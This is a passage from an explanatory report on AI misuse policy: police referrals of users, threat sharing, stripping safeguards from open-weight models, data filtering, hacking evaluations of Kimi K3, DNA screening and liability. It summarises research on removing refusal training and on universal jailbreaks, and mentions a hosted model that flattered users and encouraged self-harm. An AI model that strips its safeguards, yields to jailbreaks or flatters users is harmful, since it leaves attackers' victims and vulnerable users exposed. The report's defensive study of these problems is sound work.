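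But a looser test means police visit far more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a service's reviewers find 50,000 users a year who write about violence in a worrying way, and 50 of them will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, the company might refer 2,000 of them to the police, including 15 of the attackers. Referring all 50,000 would include the other 35 attackers, but it would take 48,000 more referrals, or almost 1,400 for each additional attacker. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio at OpenAI could be much higher or lower.

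Police could probably cope with the volume in this example. If each referral took ten hours, 50,000 of them would occupy about 280 full-time officers, spread over many countries. The greater harm would be to the people they visited, most of whom would be angry teenagers, novelists, or people frightened by their own thoughts. OpenAI has argued that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can also end in injury or death. In some countries, the police would use such reports against dissidents.

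People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the company might call the police. That matters if the chatbot would have talked them out of violence or suicide, or persuaded them to see a doctor. A company has commercial reasons to make this argument, since reviewing and reporting users is expensive and may drive customers away, but a civil-liberties lawyer with no stake in OpenAI could make it too. The argument's strength depends on how many people would stop confiding and whether the chatbot was helping them.

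For the victims' families, the privacy argument no longer applied, because OpenAI's employees had already read the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. The ban protected the company's service but left the town in the same danger, with no warning. The families also never agreed to bear this risk for the sake of other people's privacy. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm Edelson, argues that the company chose between two courses and should disclose what it knew.

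Defenders of privacy can reply that an employee who closes an account has much less power over its owner than a police officer. They also have reason to worry about the law, because Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal statute protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, people may have less legal protection for what they tell a chatbot than for what they write in an email.

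Large companies can buy more privacy than individuals can. Anthropic is introducing a system in which automated monitoring runs on records that a business customer stores itself, and by default the customer's staff review anything suspicious. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it is a much weaker safeguard if the people running the business are the threat.

The families have the stronger argument about this account, and OpenAI has in effect conceded it by promising to refer a similar one now. A general rule is harder to draw from the case because everyone knows it ended in murder. A call in June might not have prevented the shooting, because the police would have needed both grounds to act and a measure that still worked in February. A sensible rule would not require the threat to be imminent, but would consider how specific, persistent and serious the threats are. It could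 also send some cases to a crisis team instead of armed officers.

Eby has called for a national threshold for reporting users to the police. A common rule could help prevent companies from reporting too much. They now face lawsuits if they stay silent but rarely face consequences for a needless police visit, so they may start to over-report without one. Companies could help legislators choose the threshold by publishing how many users they flag for violence, how many they refer, and what the police find.

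### Warning other companies

A user banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. The Boko Haram units had accounts with several chatbot providers, so each provider could have seen only part of what they were doing.

Technology companies already cooperate through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its best-known tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints that lets one platform recognise a terrorist video that another has already found. GIFCT (2025) also describes sessions in which members' safety teams compare threats and practices. Fingerprints work for copied files but hardly at all for conversations, because each one is different.

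In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) proposes extending the forum's work to the misuse of AI models. AI companies, platforms and governments would report what they had seen, including patterns of misuse and common ways of defeating safeguards. Analysts would check the reports, and the forum would pass warnings back to everyone. Heath also wants regular tests focused on terrorism and permanent specialist units in government AI institutes. He runs an AI safety start-up and does testing work for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knows the field but could also benefit from the spending he recommends. War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, has published a related argument that governments should share more intelligence with AI developers.

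According to the Washington Examiner, Juelich sees a need to understand how AI helps the groups with everyday operations before their abilities grow into something more dangerous. Companies that acted on her concern would share signs of people repairing captured weapons or planning raids, as well as signs of work on a biological weapon.

Companies could share patterns widely, since a pattern reveals little about any individual, provided they keep the details of jailbreaks away from people who would use them. Sharing names is riskier. If one company wrongly bans a toxicologist and four other companies copy the ban, the toxicologist loses access to most of the best models and may never learn why. A shared list of people would need an expiry date, a way to appeal, and a higher standard of proof than a single company's ban.

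## What can protect a model that anyone can download?

Someone banned by every AI company can still download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer has no account to close and no conversations to monitor, and users can switch off any classifiers that come with the model, so the only remaining protections are those built into the model's weights.

The developer also cannot take the file back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, in the same way. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

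A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the two models with safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Both were available to download, so an attacker would not have needed the skill to remove the safeguards.

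Removing a model's safeguards can also damage its abilities, making it less useful to an attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only alterations that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 open-weight models in their main comparison became far more willing to help with harmful requests. These models had at most eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's file), while the largest open-weight models have trillions.

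### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model has more trouble explaining something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text they had filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about one document in twelve. A milder filter used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This two-step filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

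The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two biology tests, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best protections added after training failed with less than a tenth as much training.

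But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of the subject prevented this, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied text. An attacker who has already found the right papers needs less help from an AI, but a novice might not understand them, and chatbots are good at explaining difficult text.

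Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who has suitable text and knows how to train a model. The text may be harder to get than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly harmless collection made for research, which cost over $200,000 to produce along with related materials. Producing a dangerous collection would also take expertise that most lone attackers lack. The radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's thesis might have that expertise, but would gain less from the model. The barrier protects the public only until someone overcomes it and shares the restored model for others to download.

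Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at the size of frontier models.

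Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that analyse proteins. Biologists usually publish these models openly, and some could help design dangerous pathogens. When the researchers left virus proteins out of the training data, larger models gained only 36% of the usual improvement at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and cost no more than about $80 in computing even for the largest model.

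OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found little difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this is weak evidence against removing a subject altogether.

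Developers could also isolate dangerous knowledge within a model instead of discarding it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with about 800 million parameters that stores specialised knowledge of four dual-use fields, including virology, in separate modules. A developer could publish the model without the virology module and give the complete version to vetted scientists.

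These methods suit subjects that few people need. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little to make a model less willing to help with harm. Filtering would be almost no help against a shooting, because removing everything a model knows about crowds, buildings and daily routines would make it useless for everyone.

### Training a model to resist tampering

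Researchers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later changes. Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams tested the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

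Hossain and colleagues' 21 models included five hardened versions of one Llama model, and all five failed. Designers tend to train a defence against a narrow set of attacks, while an attacker can choose any attack and keep trying. A deeper problem may be that later training often seems to hide what a model has learned without erasing it, so a little more training can bring it back. That would explain why filtering has lasted longer.

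Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and computing power can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this so difficult that few people manage it. Tamper-resistant training is still far from achieving that.

### Testing the worst version first

Before releasing a model that anyone can alter, a developer can test how dangerous an altered version would be. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained a private copy to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker would have technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

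Even this version did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of danger. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by a single point on one and lost on the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI decided that releasing the model would add little to the danger and went ahead.

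The evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should publish the model. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical danger in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders who see the altered model's scores therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

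A result like this also becomes less reliable over time, because people may find better ways to train gpt-oss, and OpenAI could not withdraw the model if they did. METR points out that the review did not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new version. Such a company could make the model more dangerous without intending any harm.

Despite these gaps, OpenAI's test was much more informative than testing only the published version. Falcon3, for example, refused well in the terrorism benchmark, but that is no evidence of how an altered copy would respond. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported a test like OpenAI's before release.

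### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Shortly before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In its main test, the 32-step practice attack, each model had to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, and the best American models 28.5.

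K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. In another test, on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the best models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 cases on average, but K3 never did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models but solved nothing in the hardest set.

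One success in ten attempts could be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But a real company's security staff might notice the failed attempts, and the evaluators had already given the model access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it that access.

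The gap of 11.5 steps overstates how much more an American model would help an attacker. The evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An ordinary criminal may therefore get more help from K3, which attempted attacks even as a hosted model, than from a stronger model that refuses.

Open-weight models are also improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the best of them at hacking in June, reached step 11 on average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. These figures cover only hacking, and they don't show how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large improvement that two hosted models, Claude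 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. But TechInformed reports that its licence lets other companies run it on their own machines. A lone attacker could use it through one of those companies, and a criminal gang could rent enough computing power to run its own copy.

In October, Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking data from the training material while keeping general programming skills. The company said it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). This promise is limited, because an open-weight model could match the best hosted model without extending the frontier. It is also unclear how well the filtering can work,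 because attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

### Delaying publication and watching the hosts

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. In the meantime, it can see how people misuse the model and correct problems before they become permanent. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of launch, which left little time to act on the evaluation. Developers could also start with a small group of testers, or let people download most of the model while keeping part of it on their own servers. Splitting a model this way makes it slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing part.

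UK AISI treats the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If an open-weight model arrives five months after its hosted equivalent, and a hospital needs eight months to replace a vulnerable system, the hospital will be exposed for three months. Delaying the open-weight model by another three months would close that gap, but only if no other developer published an equally capable model first.

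Once the weights are public, other companies can restore some of the lost protections. A company that runs K3 for customers can require accounts, add classifiers and monitor use. These safeguards would cover most people who want to use very large models. They would do little about small models that run on a laptop, or about hosts in countries that don't enforce them.

Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, could remove copies whose safeguards have been stripped. Casper and colleagues say these platforms already struggle to find models that break their rules because there are so many to check. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights alone which model it was derived from, which could help platforms trace altered copies. Governments could require such checks by law. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*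 that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

### The case for publishing, and the marginal-risk test

The features that make open-weight models hard to control also make them useful to honest people. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to an AI company, and no provider can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. The June withdrawal of Mythos 5 would not have cut off customers if they had been running the model on their own computers. A government that depends on foreign technology therefore has a strong reason to prefer open weights.

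Open-weight models also compete on price. UK AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, and much safeguards research depends on this. Moonshot argues that such models also let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

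Supporters of openness often propose judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools allow. If three equally capable models can already be downloaded, withholding a fourth inconveniences honest users and stops hardly any attackers. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could not intervene after publication.

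The test is sensible for a single release, but a long series of small increases can pass it. If each new model makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases attackers are 63% more capable. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 one that OpenAI uses for biological weapons, would reveal the total increase.

The estimated risk also depends on which existing tools a new model is compared with. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which they used as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks. This was reasonable if jailbreaks were easy. As hosted models become harder to jailbreak, the comparison will underestimate the risk, because an open-weight model may offer help that attackers can't get from an equally capable hosted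 one.

A new open-weight model probably adds little to the risk of shootings and simple bombings at present, since many hosted chatbots already help with them. The case for withholding weights is much stronger if testing suggests that an altered version could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The harm could be enormous, and the developer could not undo a decision to publish, whereas it can still publish withheld weights later. In the meantime, it could publish a version trained without the dangerous biology. This would mainly disadvantage biologists, some of whom could get the full model through vetted access.

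## Would it be better to guard materials and targets than the AI?

A company that sells synthetic DNA can turn down a dangerous order whether the customer got help from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Some researchers therefore think governments should worry less about what an AI will explain and more about the later steps of an attack, when someone has to buy materials, break into a computer or avoid the police.

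### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a malicious page or file. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline, with only the page it links to being malicious. The model is never shown that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

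*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that the main defences belong "downstream" of the model, where attackers use what it produces. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Giving the model more information about its users would make their purpose easier to judge, but would also create a store of personal data that thieves could steal.

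Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals have some use, because they put off casual wrongdoers and because some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the purpose. They also think a provider can catch misuse more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging one request at a time. AI companies already do this, so the two sides disagree less about hosted models than the essay's title suggests.

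Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for biology. In 2024 they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were getting materials and doing the laboratory work. The first claim is much less convincing now that the best AI has far outscored virologists who could search the web. They also argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it would not help a bioterrorist. But a safeguard can be worthwhile without offering certainty. Refusing a narrow set of requests that few honest people make would lower an attacker's chance of success without blocking most bioengineering. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it.

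In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer another critic, the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They argue that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was somewhat feasible because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of AI by a few months, or else grow into government control over what people may publish. They would rather invest in "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

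They call a government measure more extraordinary the more it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also recommend better screening of DNA orders. A law requiring this screening would meet the first two criteria, because it would burden innocent companies and customers to prevent an attack that has not happened. The better reasons to prefer screening to restrictions on AI are that it may cost less and work better, and both claims can be tested.

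### Checking an order for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA online, and some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would probably need to get the DNA in one of these two ways.

A DNA supplier that screens its orders confirms that each customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA. Software compares the requested sequence with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee can ask the customer about the work, and then ship the order, refuse it or report it. US government guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also recommends that suppliers keep records of who receives such sequences, and that makers of benchtop machines run equivalent checks.

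The supplier has three advantages over a chatbot. It knows exactly what the customer wants to make, it has their name and delivery address, and it can spend several days reviewing a doubtful order, while a chatbot has to answer within seconds.

Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, but a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that voluntary screening was unreliable. Researchers there reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled a test order for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, generally without breaking any law. The test covered only one kind of order, so it does not show how often suppliers would catch others, but with so many failures, voluntary screening is not ready to replace safeguards on AI.

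AI can also make screening software out of date. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that widely used screening tools missed some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, until developers updated the tools. The researchers worked only on computers, so they did not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a further test of four updated tools. Two reliably recognised redesigned sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of genetic code), which exceeded the American guidelines at the time. The other two improved after another upgrade. Screening has kept up so far, but only because friendly researchers found the weakness first, and Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other methods.

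AI developers can make the screeners' job easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. A DNA supplier could then recognise the marked designs. This helps only with designs from AI tools whose developers add the mark.

### Screening law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaces voluntary screening with verified screening for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at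 least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and run realistic tests of suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, although a lone attacker is much more likely to be a private customer than a federally funded scientist. It will therefore protect the public mainly if suppliers decide to screen all customers instead of running two systems. Biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, welcomed the change but worried that NIST has a lot to do quickly without guaranteed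 funding.

Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November. In June, scientists and security experts called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They called the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed", but said the case for screening didn't depend on it. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. They have little to lose by supporting rules for another industry. The DNA manufacturers who signed are more persuasive because they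 would have to follow the rules, though they would also benefit if cheaper rivals could no longer skip the checks.

Britain has *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* but no general legal requirement to screen. Ministers were considering one in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares such rules with voluntary guidance and with a condition on EU research funding similar to the American policy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

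Screening seems cheap for what it might prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. That ratio must depend on estimates of how many attacks would happen and how many of them screening would stop, and nobody knows either number. Still, free screening software keeps costs down, so the benefits would not need to be large to justify it.

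### Explosives and ordinary police work

Governments already control many of the ingredients of home-made bombs. The European Union bars the public from buying the most dangerous ones without a licence and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. These controls should remain fairly effective as AI improves, because the chemistry is old and someone with a chatbot's advice still has to obtain the restricted products. They would have been relevant in Palm Springs, where the FBI alleged that another man had sent the bomber large quantities of chemicals. They matter much less in north-eastern Nigeria, where Boko Haram can capture military equipment, and they do nothing to prevent attacks with a knife or a car.

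Police can stop any kind of attack if they hear about it in time. They often learn of a plot from an accomplice, a relative or a seller. An attacker who asks a chatbot instead of another person removes one possible informant, but may leave a detailed record with an AI company. It is unclear which effect is larger. Watching everyone would catch more plotters but lead towards the surveillance that Bostrom described but did not recommend.

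### Why biology looks worse than software

Once a programmer fixes a software flaw, the fix can reach millions of computers at almost no cost. Defenders can also attack their own systems thousands of times without hurting anyone, and they have better access to those systems than outsiders do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they mainly helped defenders, and AI may too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two trials of frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems.

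Defence can therefore keep pace in software, but mostly for organisations with the staff to install fixes promptly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at risk. They recall that when malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites. In a similar period, a hospital could lose its records, and a later shift back in favour of defenders would not undo that harm.

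Protecting people against a new disease takes longer than updating software. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, while the disease keeps spreading. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who conclude that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological risks are harder to observe and measure than cyber risks, so defenders may take longer to notice that they are falling behind.

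Biology is worse than software because one successful attack could do far more damage and defenders would respond more slowly. But a biological attack is much harder to carry out, as the results of Active Site's laboratory trial suggest, so attempts should remain much rarer than in software.

Disease surveillance, which includes testing patients and sewage for unusual pathogens, gives health agencies more time to respond. It can detect a new pathogen if the tests look for anything unfamiliar, but only after people are infected. Clean indoor air starts working earlier, because ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first. If infections double every week, one case becomes about 16,000 in 14 weeks. If cleaner air and other precautions stretched the doubling time to two weeks, there would be 128. An attacker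 would find it hard to design around clean air, but equipping enough buildings would take years, and clean air does nothing against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

AI may shorten the wait for treatments. In October, Britain announced a laboratory to work on early detection, vaccines and medicines. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the government's share at £100 million, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the companies' share is credits for using their computers and models, and these credits probably cost them less than face value. A vaccine designed in a day would still need testing and manufacturing.

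### Using both

Each kind of defence covers some of the other's gaps. DNA screening still works when an attacker uses an open-weight model altered to refuse nothing. But it would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, whose laboratory already had anthrax. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention and DNA screening with detection, tracing an attack to its source, and response.

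The earlier illustration, in which AI raised the ten-year chance of a successful attack from 18% to 55%, shows what a combination can add:

| Defence | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Screening that halves each attempt's chance of success | 33% |
| A perfect safeguard on AI | 18% |
| Both | 10% |

No existing AI safeguard is perfect, and screening might cut the chance by more or less than half. Combining the two works better than the AI safeguard alone because screening also hinders attackers who never used AI.

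Guarding materials and targets would do little to stop a shooting. An attacker who already has a gun needs no controlled material, and guarding every school and shop is impossible. The useful defences are gun laws, police, and people who notice that something is wrong. Some of the first warning signs may appear in conversations with a chatbot, which is a reason to keep some safeguards on the AI even where its technical help hardly matters.

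The two approaches compete for money and political attention, and different people pay for them. Resilience costs AI companies little, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it costs the rest of society a great deal, and say developers should bear some of that cost on moral grounds. A small hospital did not choose to face AI-assisted hackers, so it has a fair claim to help from the companies that profit from the models, whichever defence works best.

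### Evidence that could change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised OpenAI's early biology trial because it measured how well people found information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment. A trial could address this criticism by having novices attempt harmless versions of those later steps. One group would have the internet, another an AI without safeguards, and a third the same AI with its safeguards on. If the second group did much better than the other two, the safeguards would be blocking help that the internet does not provide. If all three did equally badly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good grounds for arguing that the money should be spent elsewhere.

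People who rely on safeguards in the AI would want proof that the later barriers work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, proposes targets for DNA screening by 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for honest buyers to get, and enough secrecy that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers are careless. In the MIT test, only about 5% of suppliers stopped the order. If NIST's tests showed that 90% of certified suppliers identified dangerous sequences, the case for strict biology safeguards on AI would be weaker, provided that uncertified suppliers did nearly as well.

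We can judge software defences by whether hospitals and schools install security fixes before criminals exploit the flaws. The next natural outbreak will test most of the defences that a biological attack would. Health agencies failed that test with COVID-19. If they detected a new respiratory virus within weeks and contained it before a vaccine was ready, AI companies could more safely relax some of the restrictions that now frustrate biologists.

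## Who makes AI companies keep their safeguards?

An AI company pays for its safeguards, but if it drops them, most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. The company has to pay for reviewers and the computing power that classifiers use, and it may lose customers to competitors when it refuses requests needlessly. If an attack happens, the victims' families may never learn that a chatbot helped. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, made a similar complaint when he signed his state's AI safety law in July 2026, saying that without rules, a handful of companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", Capitol News Illinois reported.

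Competition adds to the temptation. If strict safeguards cost each of two rivals $30 million a year, the first to drop them saves that money and also attracts customers who are tired of refusals. The second is then under pressure to follow. If a rule bound both companies, each would still spend the $30 million, but neither would lose customers to the other. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

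Companies facing the same competition have made different choices. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI in July, using widely available kinds of jailbreak. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous subject. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but dozens for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. Other developers already use and have publicly described defences against these jailbreaks, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference. The companies' priorities probably explain more of it, although the test did not measure motives.

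### Reputation, liability and insurance

A company whose model helped with a massacre would face terrible publicity. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that a major AI-enabled attack could also turn the public further against an industry that already polls badly, and lead to the heavy regulation that AI companies want to avoid. But that backlash would fall on the whole industry, so a careless company would bear only part of it and its careful rivals would bear the rest. Bad publicity also puts pressure on a company only if people know that company was at fault. GAO's covert tests put little pressure on any one of the four companies because the auditors did not publish which company got which result.

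Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, could give a company a more direct reason to be careful. A safeguard might cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $5 billion attack by one percentage point, preventing an average of $50 million of damage a year. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would keep the safeguard. But if the company expected courts to make it pay only a tenth, dropping the safeguard would save $20 million a year and add only $5 million a year to the damages it expected to pay.

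How much a company should expect to pay is uncertain, but the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may give an early indication. Victims have to connect the company's conduct to their injuries, and the company can reply that the attacker would have managed without its model. Researchers struggle to settle that question in uplift trials, and it is harder to settle for a single attacker who has died than in a trial with 153 volunteers. Liability also has little extra effect once the damages would bankrupt the company, and an epidemic could do far more damage than any AI company could pay for.

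Insurance could make AI companies pay every year for the risk of an unlikely attack. An insurer could inspect a company's safeguards and charge more if they were weak, as fire insurers do with buildings. But fire insurers have records of many thousands of fires, and there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. An insurer might reasonably respond by capping what it will pay or refusing to cover such attacks, which would leave the company with less reason to improve its safeguards.

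### What the rules require

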